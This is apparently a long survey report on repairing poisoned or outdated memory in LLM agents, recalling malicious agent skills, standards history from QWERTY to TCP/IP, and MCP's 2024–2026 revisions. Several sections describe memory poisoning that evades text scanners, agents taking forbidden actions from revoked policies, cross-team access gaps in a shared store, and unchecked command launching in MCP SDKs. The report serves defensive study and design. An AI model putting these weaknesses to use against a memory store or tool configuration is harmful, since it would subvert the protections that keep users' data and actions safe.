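In tests on records of tool use and long tasks, six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items available to agents. MEMOREPAIR left none, though its design guarantees that result when the lineage is complete. It rebuilt and returned only 22% to 45% of the withdrawn items marked for rebuilding in the tool-use tests, and 5% to 33% in the long-task tests. Trying to rebuild all of them took more work and recovered only slightly more. Lineage tracing protects unrelated entries, but much of what depended on the bad entry may be lost.

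When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the lineage links at random, 17.7% of affected items stayed in use, and with 5% removed, 61.8% did. A single missing link hides everything beyond it, and the figures are about what chains of 19 links would produce, since 1 − 0.99¹⁹ is 17% and 1 − 0.95¹⁹ is 62%.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, seem to have found the opposite, that half the lineage can be enough. Their simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them false, and stored yes-or-no conclusions based on them. The simulation corrected each false fact 20 steps after it arrived. Correcting the fact but leaving an outdated conclusion in memory lowered accuracy on later questions from 99.6% to 90.7%.

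A language model recorded which items supported each conclusion. When a fact was corrected, following these records in the deepest chains found only about half of the conclusions that depended on it, but at least 95% of those that were now wrong. Only about a quarter of the dependent conclusions needed repair.

A conclusion can survive the loss of a source. The shop's services summary, for example, has the form "A or B", and Fenwick alone makes it true. Chae and colleagues call a set of sources a certificate if it is enough to guarantee the conclusion whatever the other sources turn out to be. The system can leave out links to those other sources, as long as it consults all of them again whenever it recomputes the conclusion.

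Recording only the sources whose removal would change the conclusion is not enough. For the services summary, that rule would omit both carriers, because either one alone is sufficient. If both stopped delivering on Saturdays, no link would lead to the summary. In the simulation, this rule missed about one wrong conclusion in six.

The two studies are compatible. Zhao and colleagues removed links at random and counted every affected item still in use, including any that remained true. When Chae and colleagues chose the same number of links at random, those links led to only about two thirds of the wrong conclusions. An incomplete record can therefore work well, but only if it keeps the right links.

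Having a language model choose those links used about 100,000 tokens per simulated episode and saved at most about 2,500 in repairs. Software could log the links with very little overhead in this simulation because each conclusion followed a fixed logical rule, but a prose summary has no such rule. The savings also shrank in a test where each fact led to the next, because nearly every dependent item became wrong. When records are short, it may be better to store no conclusions. In *When Evidence Changes* (2026), re-reading the current records in such cases took fewer resources than every memory system tested.

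### Recovery rates and their cost

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared repair methods on 150 shopping, travel and customer-support cases. In each case, a bad entry had already caused a wrong answer, and the repair software was told which entry it was. The researchers checked the answer after the repair, then asked the last question again using the repaired memory. The third column below combines the paper's recovery rate with the share of recovered cases that failed the second time.

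| Repair method | Correct after repair | Correct both times | Good entries kept | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear all memory | 40.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.03 |
| Delete every entry the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.05 |
| Have a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 68% | 100% | 9.80 |
| Trace lineage and redo selected steps | 85.3% | 63% | 100% | 5.70 |
| Trace lineage and redo nearly all steps | 84.0% | 78% | 100% | 24.01 |

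Selective lineage tracing was best at correcting the immediate answer and needed few model calls, but the plan written by a language model held up slightly better when the question came up again. Redoing nearly everything produced the most lasting corrections but used more than four times the resources of selective repair. Errors from entries left over after a failed update or deletion were the hardest to fix permanently, and 78.1% of them came back after selective repair.

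The experiment is a weak test of removing derived entries. Of the 143 that came up for removal, 141 had other support and stayed, and the method quarantined none. Its standard for support was also lenient. A travel plan with a destination and a budget could stay if one sound source backed the destination, even if the budget came from the bad entry. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o, an old model, and ran each method once. In a harder set of 50 cases, most with several bad entries, selective tracing recovered 68% and clearing memory recovered 6%.

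In practice, someone first has to find the bad entries. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test of seven recovery procedures on a store with 30 poisoned entries. The score was

harmonic mean(share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the poison returning

so doing nothing and wiping the store both scored zero. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Scanning the text for signs of attack scored 0.036, because the poison looked like ordinary facts. Neither procedure would help the shop much, since the carrier's own website was a reasonable source and the agent misread it.

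### Marking an entry invalid may not stop its use

Some memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it, which preserves the history for auditors. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether agents still received such entries. They gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement, for example a rule letting one reviewer approve a software release and a later rule forbidding it.

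Two systems returned the old policy even though it was marked as superseded, and ranked it above the new one in every scenario. Graphiti did this by default, and mem0 did it only after the testers changed a setting. Agents using these systems took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling the model to ignore superseded facts reduced the rate only to 37.2%, because the entries reached the model without their marks. When the store left out marked entries, no agent took the forbidden action.

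Memory systems often left no mark to check. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change of policy as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee marked the old policy in none of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four and Zep in six. Zep did not expose its marks to the application, so the application could not filter by them.

Few researchers test whether a deletion reaches derived copies. Ding and colleagues describe one benchmark that does, MEME, where memory systems succeeded on only 3% of tasks that required a change to carry through to dependent entries. They found no work that could prove a deleted fact was gone from every index, summary and later action. They also point out that deletion conflicts with provenance, because a log that nobody can alter works well for tracing errors but also preserves personal data that a user has asked to have erased.

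### Rules for a live shared store

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes four kinds of rule for a shared store. Access rules give each entry a scope, such as one agent, a team or the whole organisation. Ordering rules let a newer entry replace an older one that contradicts it. Provenance rules record who wrote each entry and which entries it came from, and propagation rules control how entries pass between agents. The researchers tested these rules in May 2026 on MemClaw, a commercial service they built.

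Provenance worked best. The service correctly reconstructed all 50 chains of four linked entries, with a median of 0.29 seconds per step. The test software had supplied each link, so the result shows that the service can store lineage, but agents in ordinary use may not record it as carefully.

At first, an agent with low privileges could fetch another team's entry if it had the entry's identifier, because the service checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. The operators fixed this the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts failed. Searches limited to one team returned 72 of 164 entries that they should have withheld, although a separate test found no leaks in 80 searches. These gaps also matter for repair, because a quarantined entry is still dangerous if agents can fetch it by another route.

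In all 90 cases where the service accepted two contradictory entries, its ordering rules replaced the older one with the newer. But a filter for near-duplicates rejected 206 of 400 test entries before the service could compare them. Some of these rejections came from repetitive test text, but a filter like this could also block a real correction and keep the error, because a correction such as "Northgate does not deliver on Saturdays" is almost the same sentence as the error it corrects. The researchers suggest checking for contradictions before filtering out near-duplicates. They did not test deletion or rollback.

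### Actions that cannot be reversed

*MemTX* (2026) treats actions separately from memory. When it revokes an entry, it quarantines the summaries and shared copies made from that entry. It then calls for compensating actions to undo any reversible actions, and logs the others as irreversible. The paper acknowledges that each tool has a fixed label, so the system cannot account for a refund that is reversible only until it settles. The shop's email is irreversible, and the best remedy is a second email or a different carrier.

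Restoring an agent to an earlier state can make it repeat an action. Ding and colleagues describe how a restored agent may word a repeated request slightly differently, so the outside service treats it as new and pays twice. To prevent this, the harness should record the result of each irreversible action somewhere rollback does not affect, and reuse that result instead of sending the request again.

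### What a skill recall requires

Nobody has a complete list of the copies of a public skill. When a registry removes a skill, installed copies keep working, as the fake Postmark server did, and other marketplaces may still offer it. Forks, which are separate copies maintained by other people, stay online. An attacker can also upload the same files under a new name.

A recall has to reach those copies, so it needs an inventory, a revocation list and someone with the authority to issue it.

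The inventory is each organisation's record of the skills its agents have, including their versions and sources. Content hashes will find renamed copies of a skill but not edited ones, so registries would also have to search for near-copies and ask someone to judge them.

A revocation list is a signed public list of bad artifacts that every harness checks. It could work like this:

1. The issuer adds the artifact's hash, the affected versions, the reason and any safe replacement.
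2. The harness regularly downloads the list, verifies the signature and compares the list with its installed skills, as well as with each new one.
3. If it finds a match, it stops loading the skill, keeps the files for investigators and alerts the user.
4. The organisation looks for memory entries and actions that came from the skill and repairs what it can.

Step 4 is possible only if lineage records include the skill and version that produced each entry. Step 2 has the same weakness as the marks in memory systems, since a list protects only users whose software reads it. For instance, a client that ignores the "deleted" status in the official MCP Registry could still treat a removed entry as current.

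The harness also needs a rule for when it cannot reach the list. If it stops loading skills, an outage could halt thousands of agents, but if it keeps loading them, an attacker can keep a bad skill running by blocking the connection. A reasonable compromise would be to use the last downloaded copy for a day, then pause only the skills that can send data or spend money. Remote tool servers are harder to recall because the list can identify them only by address, and an attacker can move to a new one.

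No organisation has authority over every copy of a skill. A registry can remove its listing, the maker of a harness can disable the skill in its own product, and a company can block it for its employees. Because many products read the same skill format, a full recall would require their makers to accept a common list of recalled skills or act separately on the same warning.

### Mistaken and abusive recalls

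Anyone who can disable a skill on thousands of computers can do serious harm. A thief with the list's signing key could turn off security tools just before an attack. A harness maker could block a skill that competes with its own product, and a government could demand the removal of one that helps people evade censorship.

Recalls made by honest mistake would probably be more common. An automatic recall based on the flags in the *MALSKILLS* scan would have disabled 220 skills that reviewers did not judge malicious. If one of them ran a company's payroll, stopping it halfway through could leave half the staff unpaid.

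The response should depend on the evidence. A scanner's alarm might justify a warning or a pause on new installations, but a person should confirm serious harm, such as password theft, before the harness disables installed copies. Emergency blocks could expire after three days unless a second organisation confirms them. The organisation that issues a block should publish its reasons and hear appeals. The harness should disable files without deleting them, so that it can quickly reverse a mistake.

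Administrators should also be able to override a recall on their own systems, even though some will make the wrong choice. For skills that are merely outdated or poorly written, a warning is usually enough. The outdated invoice skill, for example, still works for a business with 30 payments a month.

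## Theory and history: standards set too early or too late

A common list of recalled skills would be a standard. The companies that make agents would have to agree on what an entry contains, who signs it and how often software must check the list. If they settle this now, they may leave out something that matters later. If they wait, each may build its own list and then have little reason to give it up. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1980s, and the history of the internet includes several cases to compare with their theories.

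### Why users stay with a worse standard

The value of a message format depends partly on how many others use it, which economists call a network effect. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed how this can hold back a better standard. If users switch gradually, the first to switch suffer most from incompatibility, because nearly everyone they deal with still uses the old standard. Each would rather switch later, so the change may never begin. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

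Suppose ten firms exchange messages in an old format. Each firm gets a benefit of 2 from using the old format or 5 from using a new one, plus 1 for every other firm that uses the same format.

| Other firms that have moved | Payoff from staying | Payoff from moving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 |
| 9 | 2 | 14 |

Each firm gets 2 + 9 = 11 if all ten use the old format and 5 + 9 = 14 if all ten use the new one, but a firm that switches alone gets only 5. A firm gains by switching only once more than three others have switched. From then on, every remaining firm gains by switching, and the last one on the old format would get only 2.

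The model assumes that the firms are identical, that converting costs nothing and that each firm considers only its position on the day it moves. Its most important assumption is that the firms cannot agree to move together. The operators of ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew, could make the whole network move together. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that they permanently disabled the network's old protocol on 1 January 1983, leaving TCP/IP, the pair of protocols the internet still runs on, as the only option.

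Where nobody has such authority, somebody could pay the first movers. The first firm loses 6 by moving, the second loses 4, the third loses 2 and the fourth breaks even. Payments totaling a little over 12 would therefore start a change worth 30 to the group. A converter between the formats could also help. A lone mover would break even if the converter preserved two thirds of the value of each old connection, since 5 + 9 × ⅔ = 11, and would gain if it preserved more. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters as one route to a compatible market, alongside independent choices by users, negotiation in a standards committee and following a leader.

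Users can also switch too readily. Suppose two of the ten firms have equipment that cannot handle the new format. If the other eight move together, each gets 5 + 7 = 12, a gain of 1, while each of the two left behind falls from 11 to 3. The movers gain 8 in total and the others lose 16. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess momentum", so a rush to a new standard does not prove the change was worthwhile. They also found that announcing a product before it is ready can decide whether an innovation succeeds. A large company's promise to support a protocol may have the same effect.

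### How a small lead becomes permanent

The ten firms started with an existing standard, but Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, examined an earlier stage, when two new technologies compete to replace an obsolete one. One example is an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough more drivers use one side than the other, everyone switches to that side, and something as minor as a dog running into the road could decide which side it is.

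In the formal model, users arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose once. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each earlier user of a technology makes it more valuable to the next. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| First type of user | 10 + number of A users | 7 + number of B users |
| Second type of user | 7 + number of A users | 12 + number of B users |

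While the two technologies have similar numbers of users, each new user picks the one they prefer, so A's lead rises or falls by one at random. If B gets four users ahead, the first type starts choosing B as well, because 7 + 4 is more than 10. If A gets six ahead, the second type starts choosing A. In either case, everyone who arrives later makes the same choice.

B is the better technology for this population, worth 9.5 on average before counting other users, compared with 8.5 for A. A still wins 40% of the time (4 ÷ (4 + 6)), and the contest ends after an average of 24 arrivals. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could not predict the winner without also knowing the order of arrival. The result is also hard to reverse. Once A leads by 50 users, a subsidy for B would have to exceed 45 per user to win back even those who liked B from the start.

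Arthur assumed that nobody owned either technology and that users ignored what later users might do. However, Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in more likely. Companies with a product to promote can also try to influence those expectations. In their survey, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) conclude that markets with strong network effects tend to tip towards one product, after which newcomers struggle to enter. They favour policies that promote compatibility.

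### Was QWERTY the wrong standard?

The typewriter keyboard is the most famous supposed case of lock-in. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) traced the QWERTY layout to an inventor's efforts in the late 1860s and early 1870s to keep the type bars from jamming. The United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Some rivals had no type bars to jam, and one of their layouts had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words.

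Touch typing then arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers used the QWERTY layout. Typists learned the layout they expected to find in offices, and offices bought machines that typists could use. Changing a machine's layout became cheap while retraining a typist stayed expensive, so between 1895 and 1905 the main rival makers began offering QWERTY too. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could move to another firm. David concluded that competition had pushed the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

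His evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came largely from US Navy experiments in the 1940s with a layout patented by August Dvorak. The experiments suggested that retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. The Library of Congress (2023) reports that production rose by about 74% in the Navy's test, but also that Dvorak was then a Navy commander responsible for speeding up production. Dvorak's involvement is a good reason to want a second test. The US government's purchasing agency announced one in January 1956 and decided a few months later to keep QWERTY.

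*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the typing experiments and the early competition between keyboards. It found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior and judged it about as good as any alternative. Three ergonomic studies it cited put Dvorak ahead, by 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%. If a typist loses four weeks of work to retraining, a 5% gain takes 80 weeks to make up the loss. Retraining might still suit a young typist, but a gain this small is hardly a clear case of market failure.

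The two sides also use "lock-in" differently. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a popular version of the critics' argument, accepts that the past influences the future but rejects the claim that markets routinely trap people in outdated choices. FindLaw's entry on path dependence (the theory that early events can shape the final outcome) sets a strict test: a better alternative must exist, people must know about it, and switching must not cost much. In the ten-firm model, a conversion cost of 4 per firm would cancel the gain of 3. The firms would then be right to stay, although an outsider comparing 11 with 14 might think they were stuck. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that path dependence has subtler implications for policy than the critics assume.

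QWERTY is therefore weak evidence that lock-in is harmful, but the case that lock-in happens does not depend on QWERTY. Railways are a clearer example. According to the economic history article *Path Dependence*, new lines nearly always copied the track width of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another. A railway that changed its track width alone would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

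Laboratory results are also mixed. Hossain and Morgan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), ran sixty rounds of competition between two platforms and reported that their subjects never got stuck on the worse one. *Platform selection in the lab* reproduced that result, but coordination failed after small changes to the payoffs for outcomes that should not have mattered. An initial monopoly for the worse platform also reduced efficiency. These subjects could learn by repeating a short game, whereas an industry may choose a protocol only once in a decade.

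### When waiting is worth it

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Standards can therefore be set too early, before the harms are known, or too late, when the technology is hard to change.

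Suppose an industry can adopt a standard now or wait a year. Acting now gains 10 from a year of compatible products. If the design proves worse than one the industry would have chosen later, lock-in costs 40. With p as the chance of that, acting now has an expected value of

10 − 40p

and waiting has a value of zero. Acting now pays only if p is below 25%.

The 25% threshold favors waiting because it assumes that after a year the industry will certainly know the right design and be free to adopt it. But the industry may learn very little in that year, or incompatible products may spread and become just as hard to replace. If some risk remains after the wait, waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a bad outcome by more than 25 percentage points. For example, if acting now carries a 40% risk and waiting carries a 20% risk, the industry should act now, even though 40% is well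 above the original threshold.

The model also treats the industry as one decision-maker that knows the odds and cares only about average results. Nobody has good estimates of those odds for a real protocol, so the calculation is more useful for showing that the decision depends on how much people would learn by waiting and how hard a mistake would be to correct. Collingridge emphasized the second and advised choosing technologies that people can still change after they discover an error.

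Much of the difficulty of correcting a standard comes from outside its technical design. In *A World of Standards but not a Standard World* (2010), the sociologists Stefan Timmermans and Steven Epstein treat standards as social institutions, meaning agreed rules that create uniformity across places and over time and depend on people to apply and enforce them. Typing schools, for example, helped make QWERTY hard to replace. Auditors, training courses and purchasing rules may similarly come to depend on an agent protocol, and those who write the protocol also decide whose work has to change. A company that wants to replace it would then have to persuade auditors, trainers and buyers as well as programmers.

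### Standards fixed ahead of practice

In the 1980s, TCP/IP's main competitor was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of protocols from two international standards bodies. The European Community, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers, including IBM, supported it. OSI's designers aimed to write complete, formal specifications before anyone had built working systems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) grew out of the ARPANET community in 1986 and became responsible for TCP/IP. It asked for working implementations alongside proposals and revised its specifications as people used them.

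Bucknall and colleagues write that the need to reconcile competing interests made OSI very complex, so manufacturers struggled to build products that worked together. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The rise of the World Wide Web then made TCP/IP almost impossible to displace, and governments in the United States and Europe let their requirements to use OSI fade. A few parts of OSI survived, notably the X.509 format for the digital certificates that now help secure websites.

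This looks like premature standardisation, since the committees fixed so much before learning what would work. But OSI also arrived too late, because TCP/IP was already spreading fast through universities and research centres. A simpler OSI might have lost for that reason alone. Either way, official backing could not make up for OSI's lack of working products and users.

Standards for software agents have a similar history. The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which appeared in 1993, gave messages a common envelope and a set of types, such as "ask-if" and "tell", but did not define precisely what each type meant. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, tried to fix this with its Agent Communication Language, FIPA-ACL. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (Petrova, Puzikov et al., 2026) dates FIPA-ACL to 1997–98, while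 *A Survey of Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Ehtesham, Singh et al., 2025) gives 2000, the year FIPA ratified it.

FIPA-ACL defined messages by the beliefs, desires and intentions of the agents exchanging them. To send an "inform" message, for instance, an agent had to believe the statement and not think the receiver already knew whether it was true. The intended effect was for the receiver to believe it too. The rules were precise, but a company receiving a message could not check what another company's program believed.

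FIPA also standardised directories, message transport and patterns of negotiation. But Petrova and colleagues report that in a trial network called Agentcities, agents that followed the standard still needed extra agreements before they could work together. The standard's shared grammar had not ensured that they understood the task in the same way.

Ehtesham and colleagues say FIPA-ACL failed to spread because its complexity and wordy encoding confined it mostly to academic and defence projects. (They make a similar complaint about KQML's "XML-style" encoding, although KQML came out five years before the XML standard.) Petrova and colleagues point to a mismatch with the web, where each request normally stands alone, whereas FIPA's agents held long conversations that both sides had to track.

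But Petrova and colleagues think the main obstacle was the agents themselves, which could not reason well enough to do work that people wanted, so companies had little reason to adopt any standard for connecting them. If so, a simpler language would probably have failed too. FIPA was early because it standardised an activity that hardly existed yet. Today's protocols do not have that problem, since companies were already connecting LLM agents to tools before Anthropic released MCP.

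### Protection added after adoption

The early internet served a small community of researchers who mostly trusted one another, and its designers gave security little priority. Warnings came while the network was still fairly small. In November 1988, a self-copying program written by the student Robert Morris disabled over 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those connected. In 1989, Steve Bellovin showed that TCP/IP had no way to verify a message's stated source address, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer.

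The web did not yet exist, and changing the protocols would have been far easier than it is now. Collingridge's dilemma fits this only partly, because people knew about an important danger at a stage when they could still have acted. What they lacked was a strong enough reason for each organisation to bear the cost. Bucknall and colleagues trace what happened to four later replacements or additions:

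| Standard | What it changed | Published | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts web traffic | 2000 | In 2017, half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default |
| IPv6 | Replaces the internet's address system | 1998 | About 50% of users in 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Signs the records that link names to addresses | 2005 | Below 10% in 2026 |
| RPKI | Lets networks check who may announce a route to an address | 2012 | Only recently reached 50% |

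These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the four standards. IPv6 was mainly meant to provide more addresses, so it is better evidence of how hard it is to replace an established standard than of neglected security. Still, the technology for all four worked many years before most of the internet used it.

#### What finally moved HTTPS

For years, HTTPS was common mainly on sites that took payments, because the card industry required it. Other site owners who wanted HTTPS had to buy a certificate and install it, and even experts found the installation difficult. A site that stayed on HTTP usually lost nothing directly, since its visitors bore most of the risk.

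Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread. The Let's Encrypt service made certificates cheap and much easier to obtain. Browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites, which gave owners reason to worry about losing visitors. The US government also required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. In terms of the ten-firm model, the first change made switching easier, the second made staying less attractive, and the third required one group to switch regardless of what others did.

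These changes came within a few years of one another, so the history does not show how much each contributed. It does suggest that publishing a secure standard was easier than getting it adopted. Sixteen years passed between the HTTPS specification and the federal deadline, and the basic cryptographic method was even older.

Unlike the others, HTTPS also let a single site protect its visitors without waiting for any other site, because browsers already supported it.

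#### Why the others took longer

DNSSEC works only if a domain's owner signs its records and the network that looks them up checks the signatures. Each side gains little until many on the other side have acted. RPKI has the same difficulty, because a network that registers its routes still depends on others to reject false ones. Both are cases of excess inertia, in which most of the benefit to early adopters depends on others adopting later.

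Computers that use only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with those that use only the older standard, IPv4, so most operators have had to run both systems or translate between them. They also learned to share one IPv4 address among many devices, which eased the address shortage that IPv6 was meant to solve. A converter can therefore prolong the use of an old standard as well as help a new one spread.

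### What history cannot settle

QWERTY, OSI and DNSSEC are too few cases to show how often standards come too early or too late, and historians did not pick them at random. They are famous because something seems to have gone wrong. People write less about standards that arrived at a good time and caused no trouble, so a list of well-known cases will exaggerate how often standards fail.

Hindsight also affects judgments about timing. OSI looks premature because it lost. If it had won, people might now praise its committees for planning ahead and criticise TCP/IP as a hasty academic project. TCP/IP counts as a success for learning from practice, but it can also serve as an example of premature standardisation. Its designers fixed the length of an address and failed to plan for security, leaving out identity checks before anyone knew that billions of people would use the protocol.

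A fair test would require a second internet with strong security from the start. Its users might have avoided decades of fraud, but it might also have grown more slowly, because cryptography was demanding for 1970s computers, and lost to a simpler rival with no protection. Bucknall and colleagues establish that adding security later was slow and expensive, but not that adding it earlier would have been better overall. The fate of OSI is a reason to take seriously the possibility that it would not have been.

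Agent protocols differ from these older standards in ways that could strengthen or weaken lock-in. The internet developed over decades with public money, whereas companies have built and spread agent protocols in months, leaving less time to find mistakes before others depend on them. But Petrova and colleagues point out that an LLM can interpret a tool's description in ordinary language, while older agents needed a formal vocabulary. If agents can also translate easily between formats, a firm that switches protocols on its own loses less. That would help with a poor message format but much less with a weak identity check, because translation cannot prove who sent a message if the original protocol never recorded the sender.

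### A small core with room for extensions

The industry in the waiting model had only two options, to fix everything now or to fix nothing. It could also fix the few parts that everyone must share and leave the rest open. Suppose this small core brings 7 of the 10 points of benefit and a mistake in it would cost 12 instead of 40. If the chance of a mistake is 30%, the options compare as follows:

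- Fix the full standard now: 10 − 0.30 × 40 = −2
- Fix only the core: 7 − 0.30 × 12 = 3.4
- Wait: 0

These numbers are again invented. The advantage depends on the core being easier to correct, which requires its designers to leave out features they do not yet understand.

Rob Gingell, then chief engineer at Sun Microsystems, similarly argued for standards in ACM Queue's *Time and Place for Standards* on the grounds that fixing one point allows variety and change everywhere else. For example, in TCP/IP, IP handles addresses and routes, and TCP delivers data reliably and in order. Neither specifies what the data is for, so Tim Berners-Lee could introduce the web in 1991 without redesigning the network. HTTPS later added an encryption layer between HTTP and TCP, leaving both largely unchanged.

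The address length, by contrast, was part of the core, and correcting it has so far taken more than 25 years. A sensible test for each feature is therefore whether users could add it later without everyone changing at once. A new kind of search tool would pass this test and can wait. A version number, a rule for handling unfamiliar fields and a place to put proof of identity are hard to add later, because old software would not be built to use them.

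If every company adds different extensions, two products may both follow the standard and still fail to work together, as the agents in Agentcities did. Timmermans and Epstein describe a balance between rigidity and flexibility, in which users can adapt a standard to local needs but keep enough of it in common for the shared task. There is no formula for finding that balance, but the IETF's insistence on working implementations gives designers some evidence, because two independent teams will soon find out whether they have interpreted the specification differently.

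Security works poorly as an optional extension. Web encryption was optional, and most sites went without it for nearly two decades. Products often keep accepting an old method after a safer one becomes available, to avoid cutting off existing users, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this. Designers could publish an end date for each old method when they release its replacement. ARPANET's operators could enforce their end date because they ran the whole network. On an open network, the makers of the most widely used software have to enforce the date. They can begin with a warning, as browsers did, and later refuse the connection.

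## Agent protocols from 2024 to 2026: the record on timing

MCP is the best test of these ideas for agents, because its maintainers date every version of the specification and publish what changed. Anthropic released the protocol on 25 November 2024. Exactly a year later, Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) called it the "de-facto standard" for its purpose. Companies had adopted it before anyone knew how it would perform in a large service, and the maintainers have since spent much of their time repairing it.

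### Five versions in under two years

By the count in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the version of July 2026 was the fifth.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | First specification |
| 26 March 2025 | Optional authorisation for remote servers; a new way of connecting to them |
| 18 June 2025 | Structured results from tools; a way for servers to ask users for input |
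| 25 November 2025 | A new way to register clients; experimental support for long-running tasks |
| 28 July 2026 | No handshake or sessions; at least 12 months' notice before removing a feature |

The July 2026 version changed the most. Earlier versions began each connection with a handshake, in which client and server exchanged version numbers and capabilities, and the server could then open a session. If a shop runs its tool server on ten machines, an agent may open a session with one machine and have its next request reach another, which has no record of the session. The shop must either send each agent back to the same machine or have all ten share a store of sessions. Model Context Protocol's roadmap of March 2026 lists this problem among those that appeared once companies ran servers at scale.

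In the new version, every request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any machine can answer it. If the shop needs to remember a basket, one of its tools returns a basket number, which the agent includes in later calls. If a tool needs the user's approval, it returns a question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase says this will let its tools request confirmation before a query deletes data. The old method required an open connection, but Supabase already ran its server without sessions.

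Sessions look like a case of premature standardisation, and there are smaller cases. The maintainers added long-running tasks in November 2025, then redesigned them eight months later and moved them out of the core into an optional extension. A message telling clients that a user had finished a step outside the client was added and removed over the same period. In July 2026, the maintainers also deprecated three older features, which can be removed from July 2027. Most of these faults showed up only in use, so a committee could hardly have found them by reviewing the written design.

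The repairs had drawbacks. The version that introduced a year's notice for future removals dropped the handshake without such notice, although developers could test a release candidate and servers may continue to offer older versions. In November 2026, Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announced a slower schedule of two releases a year, in March and September. The next is due on 30 March 2027, replacing an earlier target of December 2026. New features must be final two and a half months before a release, so a security feature that misses the mid-January cut-off will wait until late September unless it counts as a critical fix.

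### Client registration: replaced but still in use

When a remote tool server holds private data, the client must request access. MCP uses OAuth for this, a web standard that lets people grant a program limited access without giving it their password. The authorisation server, which issues the permission, must identify the program making the request. Developers normally register their program in advance, but this is impractical when any client may connect to any server, according to slides from an IETF meeting.

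The March 2025 version relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client sends its details to the authorisation server and immediately receives an identifier. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was too demanding for people who ran tool servers, many of whom did not know how to set it up safely. They cite a study in which 96.6% of the real remote servers that used authorisation had a flaw in this kind of registration. Some of the flaws let attackers intercept the codes that grant access.

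In November 2025, the maintainers introduced a replacement called Client ID Metadata Documents. The client's identifier is now a web address, from which the authorisation server fetches a short file describing the client. The server can then decide whether to trust whoever controls that address. *Client Registration and Enterprise Management in the November 2025 MCP Authorization Spec* (Parecki, 2025) describes several months of work to make the rules suit large companies as well as hobbyists. Parecki's name is also on the draft internet standard behind the new method, which the IETF's OAuth group had only recently adopted.

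Clients that support every method should now try them in this order, according to Model Context Protocol's documentation:

1. Use an identifier that the developer registered with the server in advance.
2. Use the new method, if the authorisation server supports it.
3. Fall back on Dynamic Client Registration.
4. Ask the user for the details.

Only clients that follow the rules will try the steps in this order. An attacker can write a client that skips to step 3 on any server that still allows it, so a server gets the full benefit of the new method only after turning off the old one.

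The maintainers formally deprecated the old method in July 2026. They also had to improve it in the same version because authorisation servers were rejecting some desktop programs that used it. They must give at least 12 months' notice before removing it, and releases come only in March and September, so they can remove it in September 2027 at the earliest, 22 months after its replacement arrived. Servers on older versions of the protocol may keep it longer.

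Dynamic Client Registration was already an established internet standard when MCP adopted it. But MCP's designers did not know how well it would work for thousands of small server operators, and they probably could not have found out without some operators trying it. The mistake was recognised within eight months, but removing it is taking almost three times as long.

### The dispute over launching local servers

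Many tool servers run on the user's own computer. The client starts such a server by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. In April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, pass this command to the operating system without checking it. Anyone who can alter the configuration can therefore make the computer run a program of their choice.

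Bucknall and colleagues describe both positions. OX Security regarded the behaviour as a flaw in the protocol's official code, which every product built on it inherits. One proposed repair was to stop clients from running arbitrary commands. Each server would come with a manifest, a file describing it in a standard form, and the client would launch only servers it could verify.

Anthropic replied that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol's security model assumes that the configuration is trustworthy, so the maker of the host application has to protect it. The maintainers later clarified this in MCP's security policy.

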